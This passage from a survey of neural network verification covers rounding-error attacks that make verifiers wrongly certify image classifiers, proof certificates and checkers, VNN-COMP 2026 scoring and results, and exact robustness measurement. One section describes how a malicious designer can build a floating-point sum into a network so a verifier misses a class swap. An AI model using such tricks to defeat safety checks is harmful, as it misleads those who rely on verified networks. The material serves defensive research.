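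Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. For each, they found images that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. The five methods round differently, so the attacker has to run the last step of the attack separately for each one.

The result shows that anyone who controls the input can make rounding invalidate a proof. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary test images, because the attacker chooses the reference image. Jia and Rinard argue that parameter tuning cannot fix the problem and that verifiers must bound the rounding errors of the actual implementation. Some incomplete verifiers already do so for plain sums of products, by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It was still an open question whether this works as well for faster convolution algorithms, which have larger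 errors.

An attacker who supplies the network has even more freedom. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) constructed networks that exploit rounding errors in a complete verifier's MILP solver, causing the verifier to compute their robustness incorrectly.

A verifier with safely rounded bounds resists that attack, but its proof may hold only for exact arithmetic and not for the rounded arithmetic that the network runs in. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 if the computer adds from left to right, and 1, the exact value, if it cancels the two large numbers first. A malicious designer can build this sum into a network and make the later layers swap two classes whenever it is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic misses the swap because it always takes the sum to be 1. This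 is a practical concern for anyone who uses a verifier to screen networks from outside suppliers.

### Verifying the program that runs

One response to numerical errors is to verify the code that implements the network. A C program specifies the number format and the order of operations, unlike ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle reason about such programs exactly.

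In practice, software verifiers are far from ready to check neural network code. Manino and colleagues collected 912 C programs, each with a known correct verdict, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They ran eight leading verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a software verification competition. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some lack full support for the standard mathematical library, but adding explicit code for functions such as tanh barely helped.

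The alternatives include running PyRAT on a CPU, where it accounts for rounding errors, and using integer networks, which avoid most of the problem.

### Finding unsound verifiers

A false "unsat" is hard to notice, because most difficult instances have no known answer. Two competition benchmarks address this. The 3SAT networks encode 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas. SoundnessBench, designed by members of the α,β-CROWN team, contains counterexamples hidden from gradient attacks. Every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues regard any unsat answer as a probable bug. The 2026 version also contains true properties, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances.

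A verifier can also check its bounds while it runs by evaluating the network on sample inputs and testing whether each neuron's value lies within the bounds computed for it. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1.5 for f on the square, the sample (1, 0), where f = 2, would expose the error. Liu and Sui published a method of this kind in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues report that ACT includes such a check. Passing the check does not prove that the verifier is free of bugs, since a wrong bound may fail only at inputs that were not sampled.

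### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with "sat" answers that lack a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on the sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 on three other benchmarks |
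| SuperSimple | 14 | 3SAT networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on digits with shifted appearance, 3 on the ACAS Xu networks |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 3SAT networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Bright, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 | – |

Agate's total is a poor measure of its search. Its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for output, and has since fixed it. On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 662 counterexamples and Agate lost points on 661 instances, so Agate had probably recognised nearly all the violations.

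A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a low penalty count is weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox answers "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found by sampling and optimisation contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct and only two of the tool's answers were penalised. ACT answered "unsat" on all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so ACT received full credit. The other 77 properties may well be true, but the competition had no way to check ACT's proofs.

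### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also makes some counterexamples ambiguous. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results for 2025, one with a small tolerance and one with none, and the rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

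Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that met the specification's constraints only within a small tolerance. A property can be true but become false when this tolerance is allowed, so one tool could prove it and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX software on a CPU. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any "unsat" answer. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that answered "unsat", and any other counterexample is incorrect.

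Suppose the property is that f stays below 2.00005 on the square, which is true because the maximum is 2. The input (1, 0) comes within 0.00005 of a violation, so a tool that submits it as a counterexample gets full points, as does a tool that proves the property. The input (1.00005, 0) gives an output of 2.0001, but a tool that submits it is penalized because it lies outside the square. Under the new rule, contradictory answers can still both get full points in borderline cases, but a borderline counterexample can no longer cause a correct proof to be scored as wrong.

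### Farkas' lemma

A proof that anyone can check would make such rules unnecessary for unsat answers. When a system of linear inequalities has no solution, there is always a short proof of this. By Farkas' lemma, a system has no solution exactly when one can multiply its inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction.

In the part of the small network's search where both ReLUs are active, f equals 2·x1. A counterexample to "f stays below 2.5" would have to satisfy

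2·x1 ≥ 2.5 and −x1 ≥ −1

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2 and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. The pair of weights (1, 2) is the certificate. Finding the weights may take a long run of the simplex method, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted the lemma to Marabou, which stores a query as linear equations with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. A certificate then has one weight per equation. In one of their examples, the weighted sum of the equations is

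−2·x1 + 2·x2 − z = 0

with x1 at least 2, x2 at most 1 and z at least 0. The left side can never exceed −2, so no values within the bounds solve the equations.

### A certificate at every leaf

A proof about a ReLU network also needs case splits, so it is a tree. The earlier search tree for "f stays below 2.5" has three leaves, and at each one a weighted sum of known facts contradicts the assumption that h1 + h2 is at least 2.5.

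| Leaf | Facts used | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 2 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |
| Both active | h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 (twice) | h1 + h2 ≤ 2 |

A checker first confirms that the root of the tree describes the right network and property. It then confirms that every split covers both states of a ReLU, so that the leaves together cover the whole problem. Finally, it checks the arithmetic at each leaf. The checker is far simpler than the verifier because it doesn't need the simplex method or a rule for choosing splits.

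The bound h2 ≤ 2 in the first leaf needs its own justification because it follows from the ReLU, not from a linear equation. The proof stores it as a lemma with three parts: the bound z2 ≤ 2, the weights that prove this bound, and the rule that a ReLU's output cannot exceed a positive upper bound on its input. The checker accepts only rules from an agreed list.

### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds during a search, and storing a proof of each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two weight vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector shows how to derive the bound directly from the bounds at the last split, so memory depends on the size of the query rather than the number of tightening steps.

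Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou answered 113 with "unsat". The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. It fully accepted the proofs for 97 of the 113 queries (86 percent). They then passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each as unsatisfiable within 20 seconds. Marabou's "unsat" answers were therefore right even where rounding errors had made the proofs fail. This suggests using a fast verifier for the search and a slower, more precise solver for the few leaves that the checker rejects.

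Producing proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took much less time than the original query. But Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-propagation methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with ordinary Marabou is probably larger. The proofs also do not cover the simplification Marabou performs before the search. Wu and colleagues report that in Marabou 2.0, proof production still works with only some features, and not with parallel solving.

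Proof size is another difficulty. The average proof had about 13,000 leaves. An ACAS Xu network has at least 305 linear equations, one for each ReLU and output, so a proof that stored a weight for every equation at every leaf would contain about four million numbers, not counting lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* aims to produce smaller proofs because many lemmas never contribute to a contradiction.

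### Who checks the checker

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is itself a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. A rounding error or a bug could therefore make it accept a false certificate.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, rewrote Marabou's proof checker in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved formally that whenever it accepts a proof tree, the query at the root has no solution. On two benchmarks, it took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. That is slow for routine use but reasonable for a final safety check on a small network. A user still has to trust Imandra and the translation of the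 network into Marabou's query.

Other work extends proofs beyond Marabou's own search. Elboher and colleagues (2025) study proofs for verifiers that use abstraction, which replaces the original network with a simpler one. Such a proof must show that the property holds for the simpler network and that this implies it holds for the original. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, have published a proof format with its own checker. A proof format can shift work between the verifier and the checker. For example, a proof that lists only the splits is small, but the checker must solve a linear program at every leaf, which makes the checker itself harder to verify.

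### Why GPU verifiers are harder to certify

Users of the fastest verifiers still have to trust the code. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and its answers depend on millions of bounds that it discards right after using them.

In principle, its multipliers could serve as certificates. The α and β values at a leaf determine a linear bound, which a checker could recompute in exact arithmetic. However, the bound also depends on lower and upper limits for the hidden neurons, and each of these limits needs a proof. Cutting planes from a MILP solver would need proofs as well, because a single invalid cut can remove a real counterexample from every open subproblem.

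The number of subproblems is another obstacle to checkable proofs. In its 22-hour quadrotor proof, α,β-CROWN went through 1.1 billion of them. Storing just 100 64-bit numbers for each would take 880 gigabytes. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

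## The verification competition and the size of networks that can be verified

Developers of a new verifier usually choose their own test networks, time limits and machines, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has tested the tools on a shared set of problems every year since 2020. In 2026 the winning tool decided 94 percent of the problems, including all 18 about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it failed on more than a third of those about vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

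### Rules and scoring

Each instance consists of a network in the ONNX format, a property in the VNN-LIB format and a time limit, which excludes start-up time. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team picks the machine for its tool. In 2026 teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, or a GPU with either 8 or 32 virtual processors.

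A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets zero for a timeout, crash or "unknown". Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 93.75 percent of its guesses are right. The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, counting negative totals as zero. They stopped giving a bonus for speed in 2025.

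This scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. In the main track of 2026, the smallest benchmark had 12 instances and the largest had 1,080, so an instance in the smallest counted 90 times as much as one in the largest. The scaling also hides which instances no tool could solve, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points even if it decides only half the instances.

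The participating teams vote on the benchmarks. Those with support from at least half the teams form the main or regular track, and the rest form an extended track with its own ranking.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of the language that SMT solvers read. It was simple, but it had no precisely defined syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Ladner and colleagues also list properties it could not express, including those that involve several networks or several runs of one network.

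Benchmark designers got around such limits by building part of the property into the network. In one benchmark, the permitted output of an aircraft-taxiing controller depends on its input, so the designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. Another benchmark checks whether predicted settings for a power grid obey physical laws that involve sines and cosines. The old format had no trigonometric functions, so extra layers of the network compute the violations.

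Checking monotonicity in version 1.0 needs a similar workaround. To check that the output of the small network f never decreases as x1 increases, a user could build a larger network that computes f(x1 + d, x2) − f(x1, x2), with d ≥ 0 as a third input, and ask the verifier whether its output can be negative. Version 2.0 lets the user refer to two runs of f and compare them directly.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and strict types, and it supports nonlinear operations and multiple networks. Parsers exist for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, while four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. One of those four tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. All 50 of its instances had counterexamples, and four tools found one for each instance. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

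### Winners from 2020 to 2025

The first competition, in 2020, had no official ranking. Its entries included MILP, star-set and bound-propagation verifiers, most of which ran on CPUs. α,β-CROWN has won every competition since 2021. Its developers have added cutting planes and support for general nonlinear functions, then clipping in 2025.

Other teams have also moved to GPUs. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Four of the seven ran on a machine with a GPU, and in 2026, 10 of 13 tools did.

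### The 2026 results

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances on 467 networks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the first eight of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
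| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |

α,β-CROWN had the best or equal best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It lost 38.5 points on the vision transformers, where ACT's 200 unconfirmed proofs set the scale, and 17 more through a single penalised answer on SoundnessBench. In the extended track it decided all 245 instances.

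The total score depends on how many benchmarks a tool enters as well as how well it does on each. Bright, which supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered, while PyRAT averaged 76 on all 24. NeuralSAT lost about 140 points in penalties for wrong answers on two benchmarks and would otherwise have finished ahead of PyRAT.

The extended track's adaptive cruise control benchmark has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the two tools received credit for contradictory answers on at least one instance, which the rule for borderline counterexamples allows.

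### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, a new tool in 2026, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and optimised ReLU slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver. Its developers describe only the branch-and-bound solver as possibly new.

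It decided 98 percent as many instances as α,β-CROWN, which its developers had refined for more than five years, and it received no penalties. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, which finished eleventh, so they knew the field well. The task probably suited a coding agent because most of the methods were already published and a verifier's counterexamples are easy to check automatically. Experts with such an agent now seem able to build a competitive verifier from known methods in months rather than years.

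### What remained undecided

α,β-CROWN decided every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The table shows where most of the 209 instances it left undecided came from.

| Benchmark | Instances | Undecided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 77 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 40 |
| Digits, house numbers and photographs, short time limit | 180 | 28 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 23 |
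| Photographs, networks trained for provable robustness | 60 | 22 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 9 |
| Object detection | 72 | 6 |

The other four undecided instances come from four different benchmarks. Almost all the open questions are therefore about images.

Some of these failures reflect the time limit. The third benchmark in the table allowed only about 30 seconds per instance, to encourage fast verification. The tools had a different problem on the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples but no tool proved any property. The order of the results suggests that eight of the nine unsolved instances have the smallest perturbation, where a proof is most likely to exist.

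### The largest networks

The next table shows how the size of verified networks has changed. The 2026 results are from α,β-CROWN, and sizes are parameter counts unless marked otherwise.

| Year | Network | Size | Inputs that vary | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ACAS Xu (Reluplex) | 13,000 | 5 | Property 1 | 41 of 45 proved, 2.7 hours each on average |
| 2019 | Photographs, residual (Tjeng and colleagues) | 107,496 ReLUs | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 8/255 | 99.7% decided, 15 seconds on average |
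| 2020 | Photographs, fully connected (Venus) | 2,048 ReLUs | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 of 100 within an hour each |
| 2026 | ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | All ten properties | 186 of 186 within 116 seconds each |
| 2026 | Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output above or below a threshold | 32 of 32, largest in about 8 seconds |
| 2026 | VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | from a single pixel to all 150,528 values | Local robustness | 18 of 18, in 9 seconds to 18 minutes |
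| 2026 | Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 160 of 200 within 100 seconds each |
| 2026 | Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 177 of 200 within 100 seconds each |
| 2026 | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 within 100 seconds each |

### Why parameter count misleads

The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute one bound, and doubling it roughly doubles that time. Adding ten unstable neurons can multiply the number of subproblems by up to 1,024. A huge network with a small input region may have few unstable neurons and so be easy to verify.

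VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014, illustrates this. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the network's 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. Most took nearly the same time, about 9 seconds, which suggests that a first bound settled them with little or no splitting. The other three took about 18 minutes each, and probably have larger perturbations. These results are little evidence of whether a verifier could prove VGG-16 robust to changes as large as those in the benchmarks for smaller networks.

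The lattice networks, by contrast, are large because their weight matrices contain many zeros. Each network computes a maximum of minima of linear functions, which is naturally laid out as many separate paths. The designer stacked these paths into fully connected layers because many tools accept only such layers. Splitting the input region also works well, since the networks have only two inputs.

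Even tiny networks can be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues list one with only 275 parameters, in a benchmark that checks whether a controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor. The properties cover large parts of the state space rather than the neighbourhood of one point. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties, and no other tool proved any.

The vision transformers use products and softmax to combine many varying inputs, and the relaxations of these operations stay inexact after any finite number of splits. Their designers made them easier to verify by using only two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalization, which depends on the input, with batch normalization, which uses fixed constants after training. Because they removed every image that a quick bound could prove robust, the 77 open instances make a typical image seem harder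 to verify than it is.

### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks and properties have stayed almost the same for nine years, so results from across that period can be compared directly. The table compares Reluplex with PyRAT, one of three tools that decided all 186 instances in 2026. For properties 1 to 4, the times are averages. The average for property 2 is over the networks that violate it, and the averages for properties 1, 3 and 4 are over the networks proved to satisfy them.

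| Property | Answer | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved | 2.7 hours | 1.6 seconds |
| 2 | violated | 39 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| 3 | proved | 11 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 | proved | 5 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| 5 | proved | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6 | proved | 50 hours | 10 seconds |
| 7 | violated | timeout | 1.8 seconds |
| 9 | proved | 27.7 hours | 2.1 seconds |

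PyRAT was about 270 to 47,000 times faster, with the largest gain on property 9. These times exclude PyRAT's start-up, which takes 7.5 seconds, longer than most of the proofs. Reluplex could not settle property 7, which bans strong turns, but α,β-CROWN showed that it is false by finding a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

### Algorithms, hardware and training

Better algorithms account for much of the progress on ACAS Xu. In 2026 nnenum ran without a GPU and proved property 3 in 0.4 seconds on average, about 1,600 times faster than Reluplex. Its machine had 64 virtual processors, but even a perfect 64-fold speedup from parallel work would leave a factor of 25 unexplained. Faster processors may explain part of that factor, but hardly all of it. The hundredfold gain of Bunel and colleagues' BaBSB over Reluplex also suggests that better algorithms mattered.

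The two kinds of progress are harder to separate on image classifiers, since bound propagation became the leading method partly because it suits GPUs. As a rough measure, PyRAT proved 68 properties on the photographs with 100 classes in 2024, and 88 in 2026 after moving to a machine with a GPU. Some of that gain may come from changes to the program.

Training is the third factor, which is why Tjeng and colleagues found an almost fortyfold difference between two digit classifiers with the same architecture. Many competition networks are tractable because of how they were trained or designed. The designers of the benchmarks with 100 and 200 classes used CROWN's bounds during training. For the object-detection benchmark, its designers replaced most of a standard detector with a much smaller network and trained it on adversarial examples with a penalty on large weights.

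Such choices can reduce accuracy. The two vision transformers classify only 60 and 62 percent of unmodified photographs correctly, on a ten-class dataset where ordinary networks exceed 90 percent. The results in the table of verified networks therefore come partly from much faster verifiers and partly from researchers learning to build networks that are easier to verify.

### Criticisms of the competition

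Each team supplies its tool's settings and can adapt them to each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose a sequence of methods according to a benchmark's networks and inputs. A new user with a new network has no such settings, so the rankings may overstate what the tools achieve in ordinary use. In 2025 the organisers required teams to fix their settings before the final instances were published. This prevents tuning to individual instances but not to benchmarks that return every year. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as a goal for future competitions. NeuralSAT, whose developers do no tuning, decided 78 percent of the instances in 2026.

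Competitors also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, sometimes with outside collaborators. About half of α,β-CROWN's lead over PyRAT came from these seven, so they seem to favour its methods. But they don't explain its win, because it scored the full 100 points on each of the other 17, and Vibecheck slightly outscored it on the seven.

Several benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish the leading tools. Nine tools received full marks on the taxiing controllers, seven on networks that predict wear in aircraft parts and six on a set of distorted digits. The organisers entered SuperSimple partly to identify such benchmarks, and the 2026 competition added harder ones. For the networks trained for provable robustness, Kaulen sampled 60 instances from four ranges of running time, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. There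 were 21 instances that no tool could solve.

A single ranking can also hide how tools complement one another. On three instances with those networks, NeuralSAT needed 14 seconds, α,β-CROWN almost 70 and Vibecheck about four minutes. On ACAS Xu property 3, nnenum was faster than either of the top two tools. Running several tools side by side can therefore save time, but it decides few additional instances on some of the hardest benchmarks. All tools together decided 39 of those 60 instances, one more than α,β-CROWN alone, and on traffic signs and object detection the other tools decided none that α,β-CROWN had not.

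Each year's scores depend on that year's benchmarks and best tools, so they do not measure progress either. Ladner and colleagues propose adding scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year. They also suggest stricter tests of soundness and a batch mode, in which a tool could process many instances together. The time limits of both tracks add up to 147.5 hours for each tool. To reduce costs, Ladner and colleagues have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test tools on their own servers.

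## Measuring adversarial robustness with exact verification

A proof of local robustness covers one image and its close neighbours. To assess a whole classifier, researchers check every image in a test set and report robust accuracy at radius ε, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every change of at most ε per pixel. A complete verifier with unlimited time would compute this number exactly. With a time limit, it gives an interval containing the number, and for some current classifiers the interval is too wide to show which of two networks is more robust.

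### Robust accuracy as an interval

Suppose a verifier checks N test images, proves P robust and leaves U undecided. The network misclassifies the rest, either unchanged or after a small perturbation that the verifier found. The robust accuracy therefore lies between P/N and (P + U)/N.

An attack alone gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and an incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound, usually called certified accuracy. A complete verifier can tighten both bounds until the only gap between them is the fraction of inputs on which it times out.

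Ladner and colleagues report Kaulen's 60,000 runs of α,β-CROWN, 4.99 percent of which reached the 1,000-second limit. The runs cover 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional classifiers. Kaulen produced the classifiers by certified training, which includes a bound on the worst-case error in the training objective. The last column of the table adds the share of timeouts to the certified accuracy.

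| Photographs and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 10 classes, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 10 classes, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
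| 200 classes, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| 200 classes, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the true robust accuracy is between 66.04 and 72.62 percent for CNN-7 and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for its wide version, so either network could be more robust. CNN-7 leads by almost six points in certified accuracy, which is the lower bound, but the wide network leads by two points in the upper bound, which comes from counting counterexamples. The intervals of the other two pairs also overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

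More test images would hardly help, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way, much less than the gaps that the timeouts leave at ε = 2/255. If both networks are robust on the same share of their timed-out images, the wide network has the higher robust accuracy when that share exceeds 74 percent.

Kaulen selected 60 of the properties for the 2026 competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN found 11 counterexamples among the 60, no more than SuperSimple found with a plain gradient attack. Most images that survive an attack on these networks may therefore be robust. But this evidence is weak, because no tool settled 21 of the 60 properties, and properties like these would decide the ranking.

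### The smallest adversarial perturbation

Researchers can also search for the smallest change that alters each image's classification, instead of fixing ε. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). At the time, researchers tested most defences only against existing attacks, and new attacks soon broke over half of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

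The method is a binary search over ε. Suppose the small network f has to stay below 1.2 on a box of radius r around (0, 0). The maximum of f on this box is 2r, so the property first fails at r = 0.6. A search between 0 and 1 runs the verifier at 0.5 (unsat), 0.75 (sat), 0.625 (sat) and 0.5625 (unsat). After these four queries, the threshold is known to lie between 0.5625 and 0.625. Carlini and colleagues started from an adversarial image that a strong attack had found and stopped when the interval was shorter than 0.001.

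"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" used Reluplex to check how close an attack came to the smallest change that would fool a network. It tried to turn each of ten images of digits into all nine wrong digits, which makes 90 searches per network. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, yet only 38 of the searches finished. In those, the attack had changed pixels by 0.042 on average, while the smallest possible change averaged 0.038. The attack was close to optimal on average, with Reluplex shortening its distance by 12 percent, but in many cases the reduction was 30 or 40 percent because the attack had run into a local minimum. Starting the attack a small step from the original image towards the true optimum was enough to make it converge there, while random steps made little difference.

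Carlini and colleagues then examined adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. On the 35 searches that finished for both the ordinary and the defended network, the smallest change that fools the network grew from 0.039 to 0.165 on average, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can succeed with smaller changes on these images, which testing with attacks could not have shown. The attack they tested came equally close to the smallest change on both networks, so the defended network had not merely learned to resist that attack. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the defended network was easier to fool than the original, by 13 percent on average.

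All of this rests on ten images and one very small network. Later work is broader. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact figures for whole test sets of digits, and König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 published classifiers with 100 images each. At ε = 0.012, about 3/255, three GPU verifiers together settled most of the 5,000 queries about plain ReLU networks:

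| Images | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| Photographs | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |

The networks were robust on 87 to 95 percent of the queries about digits but only 4 to 10 percent of those about photographs, so a given radius can be a much harder test on one dataset than on another.

### Robustness distributions

A robustness distribution removes the need to choose a single radius. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) defines the critical ε of an image as the largest radius at which the network provably classifies it correctly. The distribution of this value over many images gives the robust accuracy at every radius. The paper excludes images that the network misclassifies without perturbation, so its percentages are higher than under the definition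 above.

The search covers a grid of 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399 and runs two queries at a time. If the network is robust at the larger radius, it is also robust at the smaller one, so the search can cancel the query at the smaller radius. A counterexample at the smaller radius also settles the query at the larger one. Finding one critical ε took on average about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time, even for fully connected digit classifiers. Timeouts or memory errors widened the result in only 61 of 2,301 searches on 12 networks.

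The distributions show that the ranking of networks can depend strongly on ε, so evaluating at a single radius can produce a clear but misleading winner. At ε = 0.012, one of the 12 networks was robust on every training image and another on 93 percent. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images, so robustness on training data seems to be a fair guide to robustness on new data from the same source. However, the same image could be robust on one network and fragile on another. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences in robustness between the ten digits for most networks, which an overall figure would hide.

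For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found the critical ε values consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. With at most 100 images per network, such a test misses small deviations, but the approximation can still reduce the number of images that need to be verified. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, summarises a distribution by the radius at which 95 percent of the correctly classified images are still robust. Reliably telling which of two networks had the larger radius took about 200 images, or about 100 if the distribution was assumed to be log-normal. The paper tested only three networks, all with standard training. In the larger study, adversarially trained digit classifiers mostly did not fit a log-normal distribution, so the assumption may fail for the networks whose robustness matters most.

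Exact distributions are also hard to obtain for larger networks. On a fully connected photograph classifier, the verifier could not settle a query at any radius for 30 percent of the test images, and after adversarial training this rose to between 51 and 62 percent. For one adversarially trained convolutional digit classifier, every search hit timeouts or memory errors, which left an average gap of 0.036 between the largest radius at which robustness was proved and the smallest at which it was refuted. These experiments used GPUs with 11 gigabytes of memory, so current hardware would probably do better.

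Adversarial training generally made verification harder in this study, but Carlini and colleagues had found that it made verification easier, and 81 of their 90 searches on the defended network finished. They ruled out one possible reason, that the defended network switches fewer ReLUs between the original and the adversarial image. The difference between the two studies remains unexplained.

### Changes that a pixel radius does not describe

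All these figures are for perturbations that limit the change in each pixel, which is a crude model of how images vary. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white, a change of 1. The shifted image lies far outside the regions that verifiers check, although people would hardly notice the difference. Large radii, on the other hand, allow changes that erase what an image shows. At ε = 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust on images of two different classes.

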